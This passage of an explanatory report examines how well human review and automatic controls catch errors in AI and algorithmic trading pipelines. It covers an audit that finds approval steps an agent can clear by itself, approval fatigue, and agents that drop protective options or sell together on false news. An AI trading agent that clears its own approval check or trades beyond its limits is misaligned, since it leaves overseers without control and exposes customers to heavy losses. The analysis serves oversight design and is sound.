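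The ceiling on quality may also depend on the work. In an earlier trial with the same main title, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks. Their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. Perhaps translators could recognise good output more easily because they could compare it with the original line by line. The models tested are now old, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that people always limit the quality of strong AI's work to their own level.

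People and AI can also make different mistakes, which makes a second check valuable. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the AI missed eight of 95 cancers, and 15 were missed by at least one human first reader. Seven of the AI's misses were masses. Four of the human misses were asymmetries or areas of increased density, which the AI never missed. These numbers are small, and because 85 of the 220 patients had cancer, the study provides little evidence about rare errors.

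### Mistakes planted in a machine's work

In the experiments most similar to a review point, researchers plant mistakes in a machine's output and have people check it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts this way on an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught more of the larger errors, from 29% of those off by two points to 41% at three points and 55% at four.

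Bigger errors were easier to catch, as people who argue for human review assume. But experts missed almost half of even the biggest ones, although about a quarter of the ratings they checked were wrong. They don't seem to have missed them mainly because they deferred to the AI, since they changed their own rating only 21% of the time when the AI's was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. Rating a video is partly a matter of taste, so they may have found some of the planted ratings defensible.

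Similar experiments with traders or other finance staff do not seem to have been published. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) covers a similar subject, but its reviewer is an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked AI-written drafts about companies against the companies' financial statements, and it could look up one line of a statement at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours.

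Looking up all nine lines took 27 minutes in this accounting, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes divided by 600). This is the simplest form of the condition for a worthwhile check, which assumes that the check catches every error and never stops a correct draft. The reviewer caught no errors without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It had 25 faulty drafts at each level, so the 32% and 48% figures are rough.

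The paper points out that this test provides no direct evidence about people. Judging by the zero, though, the errors looked plausible on the page, like the fund's mistaken order for 2,500 shares, and a reviewer who only read the draft had nothing to object to.

### Rules that assume people can do it

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, and compared the oversight they require with research on how well people perform it. He concluded that the vast majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. He argues that the policies make matters worse by giving a false sense of security and letting agencies and software vendors shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto the front-line worker who approves its decisions.

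This work also predates 2025 and concerns decisions such as whether a judge should follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. No judge can see at a glance that a risk score is wrong, because nobody yet knows what the defendant will do. The fund's forecast of a 2% gain is hard to check for the same reason. Green's criticism therefore applies strongly to a rule that a person must approve every forecast, but much less to a rule that a person must look for orders of 4 million shares.

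His point about blame applies to trading whatever the size of the error, since a firm can scapegoat a reviewer as easily as an agency can. He proposes that agencies be required to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A trading firm could produce this evidence more easily than a court, because everyone can agree afterwards that an order was absurd.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) extends the criticism to AI agents. It argues from a review of earlier research and reports no new experiment. The paper describes supervising an agent as different because the same person has to use and supervise it, while it produces a long record of plans and actions faster than anyone can read. The agent also asks for permission so often that the person stops paying attention to what they are approving, which the paper calls "approval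 fatigue".

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train many AI models on people's responses to their output, so careless approvals could train the next model to produce careless work. This is plausible but speculative. Their main claim, that supervising AI makes people worse at supervising it, has more support, although some of that support comes from programmers' own accounts of their work. A stronger test would measure the share of errors the same reviewers catch before they start supervising an agent and again six months later.

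### How far the results apply to gross errors

Most of these experiments test subtle errors in single judgements. Assessing a faint shadow on a mammogram, a debatable rating or a mediocre report takes expertise and thought. The case for review in a trading pipeline rests on errors visible at a glance, such as an order for twice a stock's daily volume. Reviewers would probably miss a smaller share of these errors than the 30% of cancers missed in the clinic or the 56% of planted errors missed by the video experts. Bainbridge thought that catastrophic failures were relatively easy to identify, and recommended designing automatic systems to fail obviously.

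She also asked how people can supervise a computer installed because its judgement is better than theirs. When they disagree with it, it is unclear who is right. This is a serious problem for a manager who doubts a forecast of 2%, but it hardly arises for one who questions an order of 4 million shares.

The tool searches are less reassuring, because a hammer among toys and vegetables is easy to recognize when looked at directly. The volunteers missed it because they stopped looking too soon or answered before they had registered what they saw. A reviewer can miss even an enormous error if they have to search for it, as Citigroup's trader would have had to do among 711 warnings.

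The rarity results therefore probably apply quite well to a long, unsorted list of orders, where the bad one could be anywhere, but less well to a list sorted by size of change, where the 4 million shares would always be in the top row. A reviewer's detection rate depends partly on how the screen shows the orders, so a firm can't infer it from her experience or the size of the error.

Habit is harder to prevent through design. A manager who has approved a sorted list on a thousand mornings may click before reading the top row, much as Fleck and Mitroff's participants pressed "no" even though they had seen the tool. None of these experiments measures how often people approve, out of habit, a number that anyone who read it would reject.

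### Planting gross errors in a live queue

A direct test would repeat the mammogram study with orders. Over several months, someone outside the desk would add orders with gross errors to the reviewers' normal queue, without telling them which ones were planted. A block after the reviewers would keep every planted order from reaching the market. The firm would record how many planted errors the reviewers caught, how many sound orders they stopped, and how long they took. It could then give the same reviewers the same errors in a session where half of the orders were wrong, to see how much the rarity of errors affects how many they catch.

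The test needs enough planted errors to be informative. If a reviewer catches all 29 planted errors, the firm can be 95% confident that she catches more than 90% of errors like them, because a reviewer who caught only 90% would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29. A desk that reviews 500 parent orders a day and plants one error in every 1,000 orders would need 58 trading days to plant 29 errors.

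A portfolio manager who approves one target list a day is much harder to test. If one list in 100 contained an error, she would need more than 11 years to see 29 errors. A firm with a dozen such managers could pool their results and finish in about a year, as Evans and colleagues did with results from 14 radiologists. The pooled figure would hide differences between managers, so one careless manager could go unnoticed.

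Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Extra trials with feedback, most of them containing a T, improved detection in the ordinary trials without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it.

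A desk that plants only extra zeros may train reviewers to spot extra zeros without finding out how they would handle a share price of $0.40. The firm should vary the errors and plant few enough that reviewers keep their usual habits. The mammogram study, for example, raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%.

It is uncertain whether planted errors also make reviewers better at real work. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms. The subtitle of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. The case for using planted errors to measure detection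 is stronger. Airports in many countries do this by projecting fictitious weapons into scans of travellers' bags and recording which ones each screener finds.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to deliberately make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In a trading firm, distrust would probably lead people to stop valid trades, so a test that plants errors should track these false stops as closely as the errors people catch.

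Even in a good test, most planted errors would fall on ordinary days, whereas Citigroup's trader entered the $444 billion basket on a holiday morning when tools were broken. Staff can rehearse such a morning in a simulation, but they would then know that something would go wrong.

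## AI trading agents: what tests and audits have found

An AI trading agent is a system built on a large language model. It reads information, decides on trades and can send orders through tools, such as a function that submits an order to a broker. One agent can cover several pipeline stages in a single run, producing the forecast, the position and the order with no target list in between, which may leave a reviewer less to inspect.

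A fixed algorithm follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, so anyone who reads the code can predict that it will split the fund's 100,000 shares into 36 five-minute buckets every time. An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. It might read a news story, look up the company's accounts and then sell, or sell without opening the accounts.

An agent can also place different orders when it faces the same situation more than once. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in 36 market situations, nine times each. After some price falls, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold a losing position in up to a third of its answers and did something else in the rest.

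An agent's mistakes can be hard to recognise too. When an input is missing, ordinary software often produces visibly broken output, such as an empty column, but a language model may produce a well-written paragraph with a wrong number in it. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) give the example of an options-trading agent that might justify a trade by claiming that implied volatility, the size of price swings that option prices imply, is at its 80th percentile. The claim reads the same whether or not it is true, and a supervisor can't check it against a price chart.

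### A test on prices the model may remember

Before a strategy trades real money, firms normally run a backtest, which replays the strategy on past data. Backtests have an extra weakness when the strategy uses a language model, because the model's training text probably includes accounts of what happened next. An agent that "predicts" Nvidia's rise in 2023 may be drawing on reports of it in that text.

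In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared a six-month period in the middle of 2021, which the model could have read about, with the second half of 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above the risk-free rate by its volatility, were 51% to 62% lower.

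The introduction to *Profit Mirage* describes a collapse to "a statistical zero", but on these figures the agents kept between 28% and 50% of their earlier returns. Two periods are also a small sample. The comparison includes no strategy without a language model, so some of the fall could come from other differences between 2021 and 2024, even though market returns were similar.

Other tests in the paper make memory a more convincing explanation. Three models answered 2,000 questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023. Their average scores ranged from 85% for exact prices to 93% for the effects of news. Li and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with random movements, and between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This may be a sign that the agents relied on memory, but an agent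 that nearly always recommends buying would also rarely change its predictions, even if it remembered nothing.

A trading firm should catch any overlap between a backtest and the model's training data after research and before live trading. A person who looks only at the backtest has no reason to object, because she hopes to see good returns. She needs to compare the date the training data ends with the date the test starts. If the test starts earlier, she should ask for results from only the period after the training data ends.

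Tests on market data from after a model's training cutoff may be too short to show whether an agent's returns are better than chance. The usual test statistic is roughly the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, and researchers generally want a value of about 2. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 reaches only 0.7 after six months and needs four years to reach 2. Newer models leave even less unseen history because their training data end later. The small pilot trades that firms already use for new algorithms therefore matter more for an agent, because the model can't have seen those prices in training.

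Li and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write a trading strategy as code that uses only the supplied data, instead of choosing trades directly. They report a Sharpe ratio 1.4 times that of the best alternative on unseen data. The code also helps human review, because a person can read it before it trades and it then behaves as a fixed algorithm. But a model that has memorised which shares rose could still write rules that favour them, so the dates need checking here as well.

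### Who has to approve an agent's order

In an October 2026 audit, Wang and Saxena examined what happens once an agent can trade. They searched GitHub and found 765 projects, 215 of which were options-trading agents that met their criteria. They also found eight interfaces through which brokers let customers' agents trade options.

The audit covered 26 systems because scoring every project in depth was not feasible: all eight broker interfaces, the two academic systems identified, the seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars (users' bookmarks), and nine less popular projects chosen for their range of designs. Each system was scored on 18 safeguards. A safeguard earned full marks only if code, configuration or the broker's policy enforced it outside the language model. An instruction asking the model to behave earned partial marks, as did a control that the agent could clear by itself.

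| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade with no mandatory human step | Can reach unlimited loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, picked for variety | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Of the 17 systems that can trade without a mandatory human step, ten have no approval step. The other seven have one that the agent can clear, that is off by default, or that a setting can remove. For instance, the broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order, but the agent that requests the trial run also confirms the order. This resembles a soft block, except that the software being checked can override it.

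Only three of the 26 systems require a person to approve every order in every configuration. In two others, the model can only veto trades that ordinary code has already proposed, so its mistakes can block a good trade but cannot create an order. Four others give advice and cannot trade.

Ten of the 22 systems enforce a limit outside the model, but that share probably overstates how common such limits are. Six of the ten come from a group that Wang and Saxena picked for variety, which they say cannot support claims about how common a design is. Among the 15 broker interfaces and more popular projects, only 4 enforce such a limit, and 13 can trade without a mandatory human step. One of the best-protected systems had three stars, and another had none.

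Controls that have been written don't always run. Webull's interface contains limits on the size and value of orders, but neither of the routines that check option orders uses them. Citigroup's London desk had a volume limit that didn't apply to orders sent through an algorithm.

The audit scored documentation and public code, so a live system may have undocumented safeguards or may have disabled some of the documented ones. Published descriptions can also differ from the released code. Wang and Saxena's September paper reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, seven of which had released code. One release lacked both the risk-checking agent and the stop-loss that its paper described.

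The October audit's scoring is another weakness. One person scored the first systems, then scored the 13 added later with help from a language model. In the September paper, a language model's ratings differed from human experts' on 53% of judgements. However, the audit attaches a quotation to every score, which lets others check it. The audit also leaves out trading firms' private systems, whose controls could be much better, so its figures are best read as a description of what retail customers and hobbyists can get.

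### A trade with its protection missing

Approving every order protects less than it seems to, because a dangerous order can look normal. Wang and Saxena show this with a common options trade. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The seller collects a payment and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer exercises that right, however far the share price has fallen.

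In a bull put spread, a trader sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95. If the first put sells for $1 a share more than the second costs, the trader collects $100 per contract. If the share price then ends at $80, the trader loses $20 a share on the put sold and gains $15 on the put bought. Subtracting the $1 collected leaves a loss of $4 a share, or $400 per contract. The loss can't get any larger, because below $95 the trader gains as much on the put bought as they lose on the put sold with each further drop in price.

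If an agent leaves out the purchase, the trade is still a bet that the share won't fall much, but without the protection, the maximum loss rises to $9,900.

| Share price at the end | Result with the protective put | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

The two positions give identical results unless the share falls below $95, so the mistake can go unnoticed through many profitable trades. A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg was similarly hard to see in the finished portfolios. The faulty order may look better to the person approving it because it can bring in more cash. The example keeps the payment at $1 a share for simplicity, but if the put sold brings in $2.50 and the protective one costs $1.50, leaving out the purchase raises the cash received from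 $100 to $250, and the worst loss is still $9,750.

Wang and Saxena argue that a customer would see "a routine ticket" that collects a payment, but they did not test this on anyone. An experienced options trader who expected a spread would probably notice that the ticket has one line instead of two. A customer who relies on the agent because he doesn't understand options may not. Two of the broker products that require approval of every order still allow trades with unlimited losses. Such losses are possible when the missing protection is a call (an option to buy), because a share price has no ceiling.

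A limit on the number of contracts doesn't help, because the safe and unsafe versions are both one contract. Four of the 13 systems that can reach unlimited loss have such a limit. Calculating the worst loss would expose the error at once, and requires only the strikes and the payment. Four of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce this calculation. So whether the missing put is a gross error in practice depends on what the screen shows, since a worst loss of $9,900 next to an expected $400 is easy to reject and a cash receipt of $250 is not.

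People also make this kind of trade without AI. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped 18%, a fund that had sold unprotected natural-gas options told about 290 clients that their money was gone.

### Four hundred ordinary orders

Human reviewers can't detect some errors by looking at a single order, however well the screen presents it. Wang and Saxena's September paper examines one such error, in which many agents react to the same news at the same time.

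Researchers first measured how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, respond to an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. The researchers then simulated a market in one stock worth $100, with traders who buy when it is cheap and sell when it is expensive. Each agent held 300 shares, followed one of the decision patterns measured earlier, and acted once every four minutes, about as long as one widely used design takes to decide.

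With 400 agents, the false headline caused a crash of at least 5% in every run. The agents together held 120,000 shares, and their orders arrived within four minutes, driving the price down about 9.6%. When a single seller sold the same number of shares over ten minutes in a market without agents, the price fell only 2.6%. Each agent's order was for at most $30,000 of shares, and the agent that sent it had a reason for it. A person approving one of these orders could have objected to the headline, but not to the order's size.

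Wang and Saxena then added two automatic controls. The fast path freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for a language model. The hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. The next table gives the average largest fall for 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions. The "2010-sized crash" starts with a very large seller, as the Flash Crash did.

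| Arrangement | False headline | Large seller | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With the fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The controls prevented nearly all the extra damage from the agents, but not the crash that the large seller caused. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents.

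The effect of a limit depended heavily on what happened when an agent reached it. The hard limits made an agent stop. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with a stop-loss that sold the position at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits. Agents running on a faster model, DeepSeek, decided every minute and also deepened the 2010-sized crash, to 35.9%.

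The fast path causes false stops, which count toward the cost condition for a check. In a calm hour, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini agents were stopped for roughly 24 minutes of each calm hour. A looser threshold cut the Gemini figure to 1.5 halts and still prevented most of the damage.

These numbers come from a simulated market with some features that favour a crash. The stock is thinly traded, all the agents think for exactly four minutes, and each sells everything in one order. When the thinking time varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still caused one in 97%. Human approval might help here, since people would answer at different times and spread the orders out. This is a guess, because the simulation didn't include any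 people.

In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 AI agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 agents would have to hold the same stock and follow the same model. Models also differ in how they respond to false news. Luna nearly always held its shares when shown a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a 2013 tweet from a hacked news account. The explanation in its output was usually that the news needed confirmation.

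The tweet also shows how memory can distort a safety test. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when given the original version, which named Barack Obama, often because it recognised the 2013 hoax. It sold in 96% when "the President" replaced his name. A firm that tests an agent on famous disasters may therefore be measuring the model's memory of those events, just as profits in a backtest can reflect its memory of past markets.

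### Few accidents on record

There is much less evidence of agents placing grossly wrong orders with real money than in these tests. Wang and Saxena report finding no public case of a loss from an autonomous options agent. Their search covered options, so it is weak evidence about agents that trade shares or transfer money.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that the agents are safe. Of the 215 projects in the audit, 161 had no stars and 198 appeared in 2026, including 129 in the two weeks around one programming competition. Robinhood opened options trading to agents only in July 2026. Trades like the unprotected put also make small gains for long periods before they lose heavily. A customer who loses $9,900 on one does not have to report the cause.

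Legal 500 reports that in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Such reports would include some of the caught errors that published accounts of accidents leave out.

### Approving each action, or answering for all of them

UK officials' positions on human control seem to conflict. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that a human in the loop "for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic". A week later, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) set out recommendations from FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, in a system that holds named people responsible for what firms do.

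Breeden, who was discussing payments as well as trading, noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned that agents responding alike to the same trigger could make a market fall worse, which is close to the concern in Wang and Saxena's simulation. The Bank is working on its own simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub. She also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches.

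Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that AI needs its own regulation, after officials had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden was more cautious, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones may be needed.

Arithmetic supports her on approvals, at least for firms. An agent that decides every four minutes makes about 97 decisions in a US trading day. A customer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 49 minutes a day, which is possible but tedious, and would probably cause the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. A firm that ran such an agent on each of 500 stocks would face nearly 49,000 decisions a day, or about two a second.

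The Mills Review deals more with who is responsible for an AI system's actions than with human approval of them. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes its finding that the regulatory framework, including the Senior Managers Regime, "remains sound". That regime makes named executives personally answerable for parts of a firm. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts that the regime will stay as it is, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

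According to Health & Protection, Mills described the existing arrangement as a framework for decisions "made by people, approved by people", and added that AI changes this. One of the review's seven recommendations is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules. The review covers retail finance. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes that wholesale markets, where professional firms trade with one another, were outside its scope except where they affect retail customers, so a hedge fund can apply its conclusions only by analogy.

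The two positions are compatible, because a person can be responsible for a system without approving each thing it does. Heads of trading desks have never approved every child order, but they can decide which trades an agent may make, how much it may lose and when someone must review its activity. The options audit suggests that these decisions matter more than approval of each order, since two of the products with mandatory approval set no limit on the loss from one order. But a responsible person who can't tell what the agent is doing may only take the blame for it, as in Green's criticism of human oversight.

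The FCA's findings on firms' practice, published on 19 October 2026, suggest that some firms put AI tools into use before deciding who would govern them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. Some firms also had no formal process for testing and approving a new use of AI. The FCA proposed no new rules, but it wants human oversight to be more than a box-ticking exercise. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) concludes that a firm therefore can't pass its responsibility to an algorithm or to the company that supplied it.

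These findings cover financial services in general, and many of the examples concern customer service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies, and the FCA calls its examples of good practice "illustrative, non-exhaustive". The findings show that some regulated firms have used AI without a working escalation route, but not how many, or whether any of them let an agent trade.

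## Designing review between stages: limits, blocks and approvals

At every handover between stages, a trading firm has to decide whether a program, a person, both or neither will check the output. A choice that suits a table of prices may be useless for a child order.

### What to give a machine and what to give a person

The choice between limits, blocks and approvals depends mostly on how much the firm could lose if the output is wrong, whether it can undo the damage, how long the next stage can wait, and whether a person could notice the error. US bank supervisors have begun to use similar criteria. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new term for AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026)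 lists seven factors from the framework, including the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

A program can easily test every output, but people have time to review only some. Human review is useful only if the next stage can wait for it and the reviewer could spot a mistake from the output, which isn't possible with a forecast of a 2% gain. Among the outputs that meet both conditions, people should spend their time on those where a mistake would be expensive and irreversible.

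| Handover | Can the firm undo a mistake? | Time available | What a person can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to forecast | Yes, by running the forecast again | Hours | A suspicious figure, against another source |
| Backtest to live model | It can withdraw the model but not its trades | Days or weeks | The code, the dates and the test method |
| Forecast to positions | Yes, until orders leave | About an hour | Large changes, but not the forecasts behind them |
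| Positions to orders | No, once the orders trade | Minutes for a parent order, seconds for a child order | A parent order, but hardly ever a child order |

If the fund follows 500 stocks and collects ten figures on each, the data stage passes on 5,000 figures a night. A person who spent two seconds on each figure would need almost three hours and would miss many errors. A program should test all the figures and show a person only those that fail, each beside the matching figure from a second source.

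News is harder to test than numbers. In 2000, a fake press release cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave the same release to three language models, all three sold their whole position. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed both recorded where a report came from and checked it against another source. A program could do both, and hold back any forecast that relies on a single unconfirmed report.

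The handover from backtest to live model deserves the most human time, because every later trade depends on it. The reviewer can check that the test used only information available at the time, and ask how many other ideas failed before this one passed. She can't verify that next year will resemble the past, so firms begin with small pilot trades. A model also needs another review when it is put to a new use. Shen warns that approval of a pricing model for end-of-day use doesn't carry over to real-time trading, and that a system that runs smoothly with five test stocks may fail with 500.

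A program can check the list of positions produced from the forecast to confirm that every position is below its cap and that the list adds up to the fund's assets. The portfolio manager should see the cause of each large change beside it in the sorted list, since a target that jumps while the forecast stays the same probably reflects an error. The handover from positions to orders is the last point where the fund can correct a mistake for free. Hard blocks should apply to every order there, and a person should see only the parent orders that exceed a soft block.

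### Five plausibility tests

A plausibility test compares an output with something the firm already knows. The simplest is a range test, which accepts a value x only if

lowest plausible value ≤ x ≤ highest plausible value

A range test can reject any share price that isn't above zero. It can also reject annual share-price volatility below 5%, which is rare for a company, and so catch a figure of 0.3% that should have been 30%. AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion produced hundredfold errors like this one.

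A price of $0.40 would pass the range test, because some shares do cost 40 cents. Comparing it with yesterday's price exposes the error:

|today's price − yesterday's price| ÷ (yesterday's price × normal daily volatility) ≤ 10

One test for price errors divides a stock's one-day price change by its normal daily move. For a stock that normally moves 2% a day, a fall from $40 to $0.40 gives 0.99 ÷ 0.02, or about 50, so the price fails. A two-for-one share split halves the price and gives 25, so the program needs a list of splits to avoid a false alarm. The test works only on the day an error arrives. If someone approves the $0.40 price on Monday, a price of $0.41 on Tuesday looks normal.

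A units test calculates the same amount in two ways:

0.95 ≤ quantity × price ÷ intended value ≤ 1.05

The fund's correct order gives 100,000 × $40 ÷ $4,000,000 = 1. The order for 4 million shares gives 40, and the order for 2,500 shares gives 0.025. This test therefore catches the small mistaken order, which no maximum size can catch. The test requires the position stage to pass on the intended value along with the number of shares.

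Reconciliation of totals checks that nothing has appeared or disappeared between two records:

yesterday's holding + shares bought − shares sold = today's holding

The comparison is most useful when the two records come from different organisations. With the wrong price, the fund's own table values its 150,000 shares at $60,000, but the bank that holds them reports $6 million.

The last test compares an order with the account's normal trading:

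order value ÷ largest intended order in the past year ≤ 3

If the fund's largest order in the past year was $12 million, this test rejects anything above $36 million. It would stop the $40 million order with the extra zero, which the $128 million hard block allows. A new account has no history, so the firm has to choose its first limit some other way.

The table below applies these tests to Citigroup's $444 billion basket and to the smaller version of the mistake, in which a $500,000 sale becomes a $3.8 billion basket. The results show how much the tests depend on their inputs. The table uses an illustrative figure of $500 million for the desk's largest basket in the past year.

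| Test | $444 billion basket | $3.8 billion basket |
|---|---|---|
| Range: basket worth at most $4 billion | Rejected | Accepted |
| Range: index price above zero, with the feed down | Rejected | Rejected |
| Change in index price since yesterday, with the feed down | Rejected | Rejected |
| Units, using the failed feed's price of −1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Units, using a correct price | Rejected | Rejected |
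| Totals: the single orders add up to the basket | Accepted | Accepted |
| At most three times the largest basket of the past year | Rejected | Rejected |

With the price feed down, the units test accepts the basket for the same reason the trader did. A program should therefore check the price before using it in any other test, and treat a missing or impossible price as a failure. Adding up the orders doesn't catch the error, because 349 wrong orders can still match a wrong total.

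More tests also mean more false alarms. Five tests on each of 500 stocks produce 2,500 results a night. If one in 1,000 is a false alarm, someone has two or three to clear every morning, which is manageable. If the rate is one in 50, there are 50 to clear, and staff would soon start clearing them without reading them.

### One number, and a reason in writing

When an output fails a test but might still be right, a person who did not produce it has to decide whether to accept it. A second person isn't enough, as Citigroup's $81 trillion credit showed, so the reviewer should also see a figure that the firm calculated separately, preferably from another source.

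The reviewer should also see one headline number. Citigroup's window could have shown one sentence instead of 711 warnings: "This basket is worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the value you intended." The other warnings can go behind a link, grouped by cause. If the software can't calculate the headline number, it should hold the order until it can.

To override a soft block, the trader should have to write a reason, such as "client confirmed the size by phone at 10:40". This takes perhaps twenty seconds and makes the trader think about why the order is unusual. It also leaves a record the firm can learn from. If traders mostly cite missing market data, the firm needs to repair the feed, because a warning that staff routinely dismiss offers no protection. After a few months, traders may write nothing but "ok", so someone outside the desk should read a sample of the reasons every week.

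Above a certain size, the firm shouldn't let the desk override anything. One way to set the hard block is to start from the loss the firm could survive:

largest order = acceptable loss ÷ share of the order's value lost in reversing it

A firm with $50 million of capital might accept losing a tenth of it, $5 million, on one mistake. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value it sold by mistake, so 4% is a reasonable loss rate to assume, although a less liquid market would need a higher one. The largest order the firm should allow is then $5 million ÷ 0.04, or $125 million. The firm also needs a limit on the running total over a few minutes, which Knight lacked.

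Occasionally a client really wants to trade $200 million. The firm then needs a way to exempt that one order from the hard block, and the trader shouldn't control it. For example, the risk department could approve the order. Raising the limit for everybody would also let the order through, but the higher limit would stay in place for later orders.

### When review becomes a formality

On a hypothetical desk, soft blocks produce 120 alerts a day for one reviewer, who has six hours to check them, or three minutes each. On a typical day, 114 alerts are false and six reveal minor problems such as an out-of-date price. A gross error appears about once a month, or once in 2,520 alerts.

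If comparing an order with a second source takes at least two minutes, the reviewer can check at most 180 alerts a day. If more arrive, she must either let a queue build up or approve orders without checking them. She may start approving unchecked orders without anyone deciding to abandon the review, because a trader waiting for an approval will complain much sooner than anyone will notice an approval that was too quick.

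Alerts also arrive in bursts. If a sharp market fall brings five times the usual number, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each, on a day when mistakes cost the most. Reviewing the 284 alerts about Citigroup's basket at two minutes each would have taken one person nine and a half hours, but software that grouped them would have shown the desk a single alert.

Raising the threshold for a soft block gives the reviewer more time but means she doesn't see some errors. The next table illustrates the trade-off for a desk with ten mistaken orders a year. The proportions of errors caught are invented, and a firm would have to measure its own.

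| Soft block at | Alerts a day | Time for each | Errors she sees in a year | Share she catches | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 400 | 54 seconds | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| $5 million | 120 | 3 minutes | 9 | 70% | about 6 |
| $20 million | 20 | 18 minutes | 6 | 90% | about 5 |

The reviewer catches the fewest errors at the lowest threshold, even though it shows her all of them. That threshold would also look the most careful in a policy document. A firm that wants the reviewer to see more orders should hire a second reviewer or make the tests more precise, because adding alerts alone weakens the check.

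Logs can show that a review has become a formality. If the median approval takes four seconds, the reviewer isn't opening a second source. A high approval rate is much weaker evidence, since even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly everything when nearly everything is sound.

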